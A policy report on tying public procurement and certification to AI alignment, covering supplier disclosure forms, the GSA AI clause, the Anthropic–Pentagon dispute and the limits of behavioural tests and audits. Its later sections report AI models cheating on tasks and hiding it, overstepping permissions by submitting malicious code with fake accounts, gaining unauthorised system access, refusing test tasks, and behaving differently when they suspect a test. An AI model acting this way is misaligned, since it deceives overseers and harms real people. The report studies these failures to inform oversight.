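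Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring a 3. On training data, 22 forms scored a 1 and only seven scored a 3. No form scored a 3 for performance, and 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy.

One supplier of a chatbot for office staff claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback" and scored a 1. The supplier of a similar chatbot reported that 79.5% of its answers were correct and relevant by its own measure, against a target of 90%. It scored a 2 because it did not explain how it had tested. A buyer without technical training could easily prefer the first chatbot, even though the second supplier disclosed more and admitted missing its target, so suppliers that answer frankly could lose sales.

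Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form served partly as marketing. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry, and one supplier hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its entry. Another answered the question about performance with a selling point, that its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. Some buyers wanted this kind of answer. A finance specialist at one city cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

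Suppliers also had more legitimate reasons to disclose little. They feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain their methods. Many had built their product on another company's model and could not find out what data it was trained on. So a low score does not show that a product works badly, or even that its supplier never tested it.

The form was more useful for starting a conversation. When asked about conditions in which its product performs poorly, one supplier replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A buyer learns almost nothing from that answer, but it suggests what to ask next. A privacy specialist at another city described a supplier that gave the best answer it could, though an imperfect one, because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it.

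This is a problem for anyone who wants to tie payment to such a form. If suppliers are candid because little depends on their answers, they will probably become more guarded once a contract depends on them. A payer could counter this by penalising false answers and keeping answers confidential, but neither would make a vague answer more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether compulsory disclosure, as in the European Union's AI Act, elicits more or less information.

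Some agencies look for outside certificates instead. They treat general security standards, such as SOC 2 and those of the standards body ISO, as signs of a well-run supplier, because nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour. People in the coalition have discussed creating a "GovAI Stamp of Approval" for AI models. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against basing a certificate on the FactSheet alone. None of these 39 forms would have earned a stamp that required a 3 for performance, but many suppliers that reported no results would have qualified if the stamp had required only a relevant answer to each question.

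The suppliers in this study had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so others may disclose even less. The 39 forms are a small share of those in use, and scoring them took some judgement. But none of them gave a full account of testing, and strict scoring is unlikely to explain that. Like the federal model cards for health software, the form has no pass mark, so a supplier can leave out its results and still satisfy the requirement.

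### The federal AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that many federal agencies use to buy goods and services. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Suppliers objected strongly, and in June GSA published a heavily revised version for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The table draws on the March text and on a comparison of the two drafts in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

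| | March draft | June redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors |
| Disclosure | All AI used on the contract, plus documents on testing, biases and limits on request | Documents, but no source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Data | Government owns inputs and outputs, and suppliers may not train models on them | Same, with protection for material the supplier already owned |
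| Testing and remedies | Government can test at any time and suspend use | Supplier gets written notice, an explanation and a chance to correct bias before it owes shutdown costs |
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Purposes set out in the contract |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Suppliers must "maximize" use of American-controlled models |

The March draft's design for testing was better than anything in meaningful use. Agencies could run automated tests on the AI system in the form their own staff used, and suppliers had to provide the tools for this. These tests would cover the installed product's settings and permissions, which certification of hospital software mostly missed. Agencies could also keep their test questions secret, so a supplier could not prepare for them the way eClinicalWorks prepared its sixteen drug codes.

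The draft also required a supplier to make a reasonable effort, before replacing a model, to give the government access to both versions side by side, for 30 days for a major update and 15 for a minor one. An agency with tests ready could run them on both versions and compare the results. If a change weakened the model's safety guardrails, the supplier had to tell the government within seven days of noticing. An AI agent also had to summarise the steps it took, so staff could trace how it had reached a result.

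The June changes addressed some of the suppliers' complaints. PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the softer approach to foreign ownership but still wanted a phased start and a clearer scope. More than 75 comments arrived over the summer, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a dispute about who should bear the duties.

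Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold the platform responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected that some duties would fall on the publishers of open models, which anyone can download. Such a publisher may have no contract with the government and never see its data. Both objections have some merit, because a duty does little good if the company can't carry it out. But a buyer that fully accepted both would have nobody to hold responsible when an open model failed on a contractor's platform. The contractor at least chose the model and could test it before offering it.

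GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies as policy before any formal regulation. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA also planned to include it in its main set of standing contracts from 6 November. Formal rulemaking was still to come as of late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). GSA can therefore rescind or rewrite the clause, and it may be as short-lived as ONC's model cards.

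The final version of the GSA policy covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier's share of the shutdown costs cannot exceed 25% of the value of the affected order (for example, $1 million on a $4 million order). Suppliers still have seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

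Two parts of the clause come close to rewarding alignment properties. The first requires suppliers to report weaker guardrails, though the supplier judges which changes are material. The second requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. This is a form of honesty, and an agency could test it by asking questions that have no reliable answer. But a supplier can make reasonable efforts and still deliver a model that sounds certain when it shouldn't, so a poor test result would not necessarily show a breach.

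The clause's effect depends largely on whether agencies run tests, which it allows but does not require. Suspension is a heavy penalty, so occasional tests might be enough to deter faking. An agency that never tests has to rely on suppliers' evidence of compliance, which includes attestations from subcontractors and records of the suppliers' own checks. A shared federal team could write one set of tests for many agencies, which would cost much less than having each agency write its own.

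The buyer's control over the tests could also allow political misuse. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts set out such principles. The final clause mostly drops them but still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which it does not define. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this to reject suppliers over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks that the shorter text leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for suppliers to game a safety test, but it could also prevent outsiders from noticing a political one. Letting an independent reviewer see the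 questions would reduce that risk without revealing them to suppliers.

### When the buyer objects to a safeguard

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract barred use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Lawfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the failed talks that followed, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

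President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes her view that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes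 the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems for now.

Beyond its dislike of safeguards, the government argues that Anthropic might manipulate its models and so undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Any buyer would worry about software that its maker could change mid-operation. It is also reasonable that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out.

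On the other side, the Pentagon had signed a contract that openly stated the restrictions, which is quite different from secret sabotage. A use can also be lawful but unsafe, for example if a model is not reliable enough to choose targets without a person checking. The supplier may know more about the model's reliability than the buyer. The rulings depended on whether the government had acted within its powers, and neither court had to decide whether the two restrictions were wise.

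The dispute shows that public buyers can use payment conditions to reward suppliers for removing safeguards as easily as for adopting them. Under "any lawful use" terms, a supplier can win the contract only if it drops its restrictions. This would give suppliers with the fewest restrictions an advantage in the public market, regardless of the quality of their safety work.

GSA's March draft would have extended a similar condition to civilian agencies. It required that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A supplier could therefore apparently keep a refusal that the model had learned in training, but might have to remove a separate filter that blocked the same request. That distinction has little to do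 with safety, and it would have discouraged suppliers from using filters, which are often easier to inspect and correct than a model's training. The June redraft limited the government's licence to the purposes in each contract, so an agency and its supplier could again agree on what the model was for.

Government pressure can also reverse quickly. GSA had carried out the president's order against Anthropic, but on 3 April, a day after a court injunction took effect, it announced that it was restoring the company's technology to its earlier status, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A supplier deciding whether to build an expensive safeguard for public customers has to consider that the next officials may treat it as a defect.

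### How much leverage public money has

A $200 million contract is large for most software companies but small for the biggest AI developers, which now have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the contract would be 1% of a year's revenue even if the government paid all of it in one year.

Suppose that company keeps half of its government sales, or $100 million, as profit. It would accept a testing requirement that costs $20 million a year, because it would still make $80 million from the contract. But if the requirement also changed the model for everyone and lost the company 2% of its other sales, those lost sales would cost it about $198 million at the same profit margin, and it would do better to give up the government's business. Direct purchasing can therefore probably pay for tests, documents and special settings for public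 customers, but not for a different approach to building the model.

Anthropic let a $200 million contract fall into dispute instead of dropping two restrictions. This is consistent with the estimate, but the company may have acted on principle and not on a calculation of profit. One contract is also a poor guide to total public demand, which includes other agencies, states, cities, and AI that agencies buy inside other products.

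The government has more leverage when its conditions also cover what other companies buy. The Pentagon's designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which put more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the loss of its own Pentagon contract. The meaningful use programme similarly affected software suppliers through their customers. A government could also require its contractors to use assessed AI models. GSA's final clause moves away from this approach by exempting AI that contractors use only internally.

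Public buyers also have far more influence over small suppliers than over the developers of the underlying models. Of the nine supplier staff whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed, eight worked at organisations with at most 50 people, and several of their products were designed for public agencies. A city can be an important customer for such a company. But a small supplier that builds on another company's model can change the model's instructions, tools and permissions but usually not its training, which limits the supplier's control over how the model behaves.

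Suppliers have leverage too. During the comment period, companies warned GSA that they might look for government contracts outside its system. Between March and the final clause, GSA dropped its ban on foreign AI and its broad licence, and narrowed the clause's scope. Some of these changes improved the clause, so they are not all evidence of weakness. Still, an agency that needs the most capable models has few suppliers, and a developer that can do without the agency's money can more easily refuse its terms.

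### Health payers

Medicare has begun to pay AI companies directly, but it ties the payment to savings rather than safety. In January 2026, CMS started WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in six states. The companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. They receive a share of what Medicare saves on care they find unnecessary.

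Suppose a company receives 10% of the savings when it refuses a treatment, and the treatment costs $5,000. It then earns $500 for each refusal and nothing for each approval. Among 100 borderline requests, half of them justified, a company that refuses only the unjustified ones earns $25,000. A company that refuses all 100 earns $50,000, half of it from wrongly denied care. If Medicare's only penalty is to take back the fee when a patient wins an appeal, the company loses almost nothing by refusing justified requests.

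CMS built in some protection by adjusting the companies' pay for quality and requiring a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment. How well the adjustment works depends on its size, since a 5% cut would not outweigh a doubling of income. The clinician, like the clerk who approves benefit changes, needs the time and independence to overrule the AI. An AI tool could also pass every accuracy test on clear cases while its owner sets it to lean towards refusal on borderline ones. To detect this, a payer would have to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appeals.

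The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has taken a softer approach. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, keep monitoring tools after installation and report safety problems confidentially. These measures are closer to working practices than a supplier's form is, and they fit with hospitals' varied Leapfrog scores, which showed that local settings matter.

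The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital loses no money by ignoring it. If the commission moved the guidance into its accreditation standards, AI oversight would become part of how thousands of hospitals qualify for Medicare payment, without a new AI law. Lam and colleagues' comparison of accredited and state-inspected hospitals is only modestly encouraging. An inspector could confirm that an AI committee exists and keeps minutes, but would learn more by asking which tools the committee had restricted or switched off, and why.

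### South Korea's preference for certified AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, directs public bodies that want to use "high-impact" AI to give purchasing priority to products with a safety and reliability certificate. High-impact AI means AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. A separate article gives similar priority to products whose effects on people's basic rights have been assessed.

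A preference is weaker than an eligibility rule, because an uncertified supplier can still win. This protects small companies and lets an agency buy a much better product that lacks a certificate. But the incentive to certify then depends on how much weight buyers give the certificate, which the Act does not fix. Suppose certification costs a supplier $1 million and raises its chance of winning a contract from 30% to 40%. If the contract would bring $5 million in profit, the certificate adds $500,000 in expected profit per bid, so the supplier recovers the cost only if it expects to make at least two such bids while the certificate is valid.

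The two kinds of priority also rest on different evidence. A certificate involves a finding by someone other than the supplier, while the Act calls on suppliers to try to assess their own products' effects on rights. If buyers give both the same weight, suppliers will tend to choose the cheaper one, usually their own assessment.

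## Tests of AI models: can alignment properties be certified?

A preference for certified AI, like South Korea's, rewards alignment only if a certifier can measure it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which tests leading models before release, describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". With today's tests, a certifier can quickly show that a model lacks this reliability, but showing that a model has it is much harder, partly because the newest models often suspect they are being tested.

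### Six kinds of evidence

A certifier could ask for documents, company processes or security controls. It could also examine a model's behavior in tests, its behavior in use, or its internal activity as it runs. Each of these can support some claim about alignment, but a supplier can meet each requirement with a model that lacks the claimed property.

| Evidence | Alignment claim it could support | Cheapest way to satisfy it without the property |
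|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer has looked for misbehaviour and disclosed what it found | Write a persuasive report and leave the model as it is |
| Company processes | Someone can stop the release of a model that misbehaves | Hold reviews that approve every release |
| Security controls | A model that misbehaves can do only limited harm | Contain the model without improving its behaviour |
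| Behaviour in tests | The model keeps to its permissions and reports its own mistakes in situations like those tested | Train the model on the test situations |
| Behaviour in use | The model rarely breaks its limits in real work | Keep few records, or search them badly |
| The model's internals | The model behaves well for reasons other than having recognised a test | Choose a measure that rarely finds a problem |

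The best documents are already far more detailed than the model cards for medical software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misaligned models from eight numbered claims, which critics can challenge separately. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

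But the developer decides what "low" means. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic changed its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after several incidents were discovered. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for the next version. He objects that the company's risk assessments rest on judgement instead of thresholds fixed in advance, though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. A payer could hardly make "low risk" a condition of payment if the supplier both defines and awards the rating.

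Processes are a little harder to fake because a certifier can ask for an example of a review that delayed or changed a release. But a new supplier may truthfully have none, and an established supplier can cite a minor delay.

Security controls are probably the easiest of the six to certify, but they are not evidence of alignment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A correct network setting would have kept the models out of those systems without solving either alignment problem. A payer still has good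 reason to require these controls, since they limit harm whether or not the model is aligned.

### What behavioural tests have found

A model's honesty about its own work is one of the easier alignment properties to test, because the tester can compare the model's account with a record of what it did. The results so far are poor. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the detection software may miss some cases.

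Testers can also check whether a model keeps to its permissions. In July 2026 AISI identified an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, although AISI found that no harm resulted.

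With nine failures in 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in that exercise is roughly 11% to 35%. Even the lower figure would be unacceptable in a product that a public body deploys on the internet, so a few dozen runs were enough to show that the failure rate was too high for such use.

After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI each investigated how several models behave in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive, but that they disagree about whether newer models seemed to behave better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A payer that rewarded the improvement might therefore be paying for models that recognise tests rather than for better alignment.

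A single alignment score could also hide a decline. In simulated office work, a new model might take fewer improper actions than its predecessor but more often fail to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Its overall score could then rise even though it had become less honest.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If a certificate named only "the model", a buyer would not know which instructions, safeguards and permissions the certifier had tested.

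A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but two models frequently refused to take part, which left the testers with less behaviour to observe. AISI adds that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

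### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is common in the newest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise a test too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test.

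Hospitals seem to provide slightly better care during inspections, and tying payment to certification might similarly encourage AI models to behave better in tests than in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model may present itself as more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that its release depends on appearing safe. That inference would be correct under a rule that paid only for certified models.

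A model that considers it might be in a test may not act differently because of it. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to what a certifier needs. An investigator reviews records of the model's behaviour using interpretability tools, which give partial readings of what the model represents internally. A judge then scores each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made.

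Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier Claude models. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model with what cheema calls "evaluation invariance" would behave the same whether or not it believed it was being tested, so its awareness would not harm the results.

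Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

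Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think the setting is simulated. Such behaviour shows that the model will break its limits under some conditions, including when it mistakes a real setting for a simulated one. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence of alignment, because it may show only that the model keeps to its limits when it thinks someone is checking. This makes test results a better basis for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

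### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a certifier runs *n* independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

3,000 clean runs support the claim that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. An agent that handles 400 benefit claims a day would then fail, on average, at most once every two and a half days.

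This assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it would in real work. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the certifier has to discard the clean runs in which the model was suspicious, because they don't show how it would behave in real work. If a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, only 4% remain.

| Which of the 3,000 clean runs count | Number | Failure rate below |
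|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Those in which awareness did not shape a choice (57%) | 1,710 | 0.18% |
| Those in which the model did not consider that it was in a test (4%) | 120 | 2.5% |

At a failure rate of 2.5%, the benefits agent could fail ten times a day. To get back to a bound of 0.1%, the certifier would need 75,000 runs without a failure instead of 3,000.

The 2.5% is a worst-case upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model can suspect a test without behaving differently in it, and one that always considers the possibility might behave equally well everywhere. The middle row uses Anthropic's 43% and gives a bound not much higher than the original one. The two percentages come from different sets of tests, so the table shows how much the bound depends on the assumption, not which assumption is right. The 120 remaining runs might also be unrepresentative,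 for example if the model is least suspicious of simple tasks that offer little chance to misbehave.

A certifier could try to measure the effect by giving the model the same tasks in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the model fails 5 of 1,000 artificial tasks and 20 of 1,000 realistic ones, the artificial test understates the failure rate about fourfold. If the rates match, the certifier has some reason to count the suspicious runs. This works only for failures common enough to measure. If the model fails no tasks in either version, the comparison gives almost no information about the gap, and the rare, serious failures that a payer most wants to exclude are the least likely to appear in either version.

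The runs may also not be independent, a problem that is easier to overlook. A certifier might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios a hundred times each. If the model always responds the same way to the same scenario, the certifier has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. A payer that asks only for the number of runs gives the certifier a reason to repeat cheap scenarios.

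### Evidence from use and from inside the model

Records of real work avoid part of this difficulty because the tasks are genuine and there are many more of them. But a record helps only if someone can recognise misbehaviour in it. If a monitoring system finds no violations in 3,000 tasks, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1% if the system catches every violation, 0.2% if it catches half, and 1% if it catches one in ten. A payer therefore needs to know what share of violations the system catches in order to interpret a clean record.

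AI companies often have one model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. That text can reveal whether a model knows it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that OpenAI hosts. But the method may not stay reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make such monitoring work, and report that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to monitor, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

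Searches of old records can also miss incidents. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these records, which contained a fourth incident, only while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

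The company then searched roughly 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, although the reviewer was a model from the same family as the ones under investigation. The records came mostly from tests and training, so a certifier checking ordinary use would also need access to customers' data. An outsider's request exposed the gap in the first search, and a certifier with the right to demand records might expose similar gaps.

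In principle, evidence from a model's internals is the most promising answer to evaluation awareness, because it does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's 43% is an early example, but a payer could not yet base a pass mark on it. cheema found the measure's wording confusing and the published results incomplete, and no outside standard defines which readings count as awareness or how strong they must be. A developer required to stay below 40% could probably do so by changing the judge's instructions.

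### How deep an audit has to go

Whether a certifier can use any of this evidence depends on how much the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much to trust an audit of a leading AI company. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of access to several versions of a system, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
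| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results, and whether customers get the model that the auditors examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
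| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Compliance even by a company determined to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and that the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if major investment began soon.

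Outside evaluations of new models still look much like AAL-1. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, a questionnaire, scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with one employee. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The evaluation covered a capability, the model's ability to do AI research, and assessing alignment would take longer. Even capability is hard to bound from outside, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do after testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks.

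A correct audit can still mislead if it covers the wrong system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes companies that run many versions of a model, so that auditors examine the best-behaved product while a riskier one runs elsewhere. A small change in instructions or tools can also make a finding out of date within days. Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that buyers cannot easily notice such changes, because the seller of a hosted model can change its quality through settings that customers never see. AAL-2 partly addresses this by having auditors verify that the model in use is the one they tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

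The levels measure confidence in the company more than confidence in the model, so an AAL-3 certificate could be excellent evidence that a developer has told the truth but only moderate evidence that its model is aligned. Most of the extra access at the higher levels helps auditors detect a developer that hides something. With evaluation awareness, a company can report its tests truthfully and still be wrong about how its model will behave, because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. AAL-2 auditors would look for models that hold back in tests, but even at AAL-3 the best available alignment techniques could have unknown weaknesses.

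Auditors and methods that work are in short supply. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest developers. If a company has $20 billion in annual revenue, a $4 million annual audit would take 0.02% of that revenue.

### Certifying now or waiting

One reason to certify now is that buyers rely mostly on the supplier's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that even a limited audit adds meaningful evidence to self-assessment. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that governments include audit requirements in public purchasing.

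Crude tests can also catch common failures. If a model oversteps its permissions in 5% of runs, a certifier that does 43 runs has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. For a model that oversteps as often as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, the chance of missing the problem in 43 similar runs is below one in 20,000. Models with failures this common have reached customers or nearly reached them, so a certifier can do some good without solving evaluation awareness. Waiting for better measures may also delay them, since few companies will train auditors or develop methods until someone pays for audits.

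The reply is that a weak certificate gives buyers false confidence, so they supervise less. Suppose an uncertified agent oversteps its permissions in 200 of 10,000 tasks and human reviewers catch 80% of these, so 40 get through. The city then switches to a certified agent that oversteps in only 100. If the city cuts its review staff because of the certificate and the remaining reviewers catch half, 50 get through, which is 10 more than before even though the agent oversteps half as often.

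Suppliers can add to the problem by training their next models on a known test format. Failures would then become rarer in the test but not in use, and the certificate would mislead buyers most after they had come to rely on it.

The risk of false confidence depends heavily on what the certificate claims. No current test can support the claim "This model is aligned." A certifier could defend the narrower statement that a named version, with stated instructions and permissions, broke no limits in 3,000 varied tests, and that in 96% of them it considered that it might be in a test. A buyer that reads this statement has little reason to dismiss its own reviewers, but one that sees only a seal might dismiss them. A payment system that checks only for a valid certificate number does not process the statement at all.

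On balance, the evidence favours certifying security controls now and rejecting models that fail behavioural tests. The case for rejection is strongest when the tests check whether a model reports its own work honestly and keeps to its permissions, because testers can establish what happened. The evidence does not yet support certifying that a model is free of rare or deliberate misbehaviour. If the model detects that it may be in a test, a clean result is too weak to justify less supervision, however many times the certifier repeats the test.

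## What a condition that rewards alignment would need

Suppose a state agency pays $10 million for an AI agent that will process a million benefit claims over two years. The agency wants the agent to stay within its permissions and report its own work honestly. A contract can make doing the safety work cheaper for the supplier than faking it, but only if the agency's checks catch fakers often enough.

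### Behaviour that a tester can count

Nobody can enforce a clause that says "the agent must be aligned". The contract has to name behaviour that leaves a record.

| What the agency wants | Rule in the contract | How a tester finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The agent changes a payment only after a named clerk approves the change | Compare the payment log with the approval log |
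| Respect for permissions | The agent opens only the records that the claim requires | Read the access log |
| Honesty about its own work | The agent reports every step it skipped or could not finish | Compare its report with the log |

The agency should count violations of each rule separately, because a good average can hide a poor result on one rule. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the software-assisted shortlisting of job seekers at Barcelona's public employment agency. Overall, women and men had almost the same outcomes, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of men's rate.

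An agent could follow all three rules by passing every claim to a clerk, so the contract also needs ordinary targets for speed and accuracy. It should not copy Medicare's WISeR pilot, which rewards refusals by paying the supplier a share of the money saved. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) warns that paying health AI vendors by financial results can also lead them to exaggerate how ill patients are.

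### Evidence and testers

The agency should base payment on logs that it holds and on tests by an outsider. The supplier's attestation is still worth having, because a false one creates legal liability, but the agency should not pay on the basis of it.

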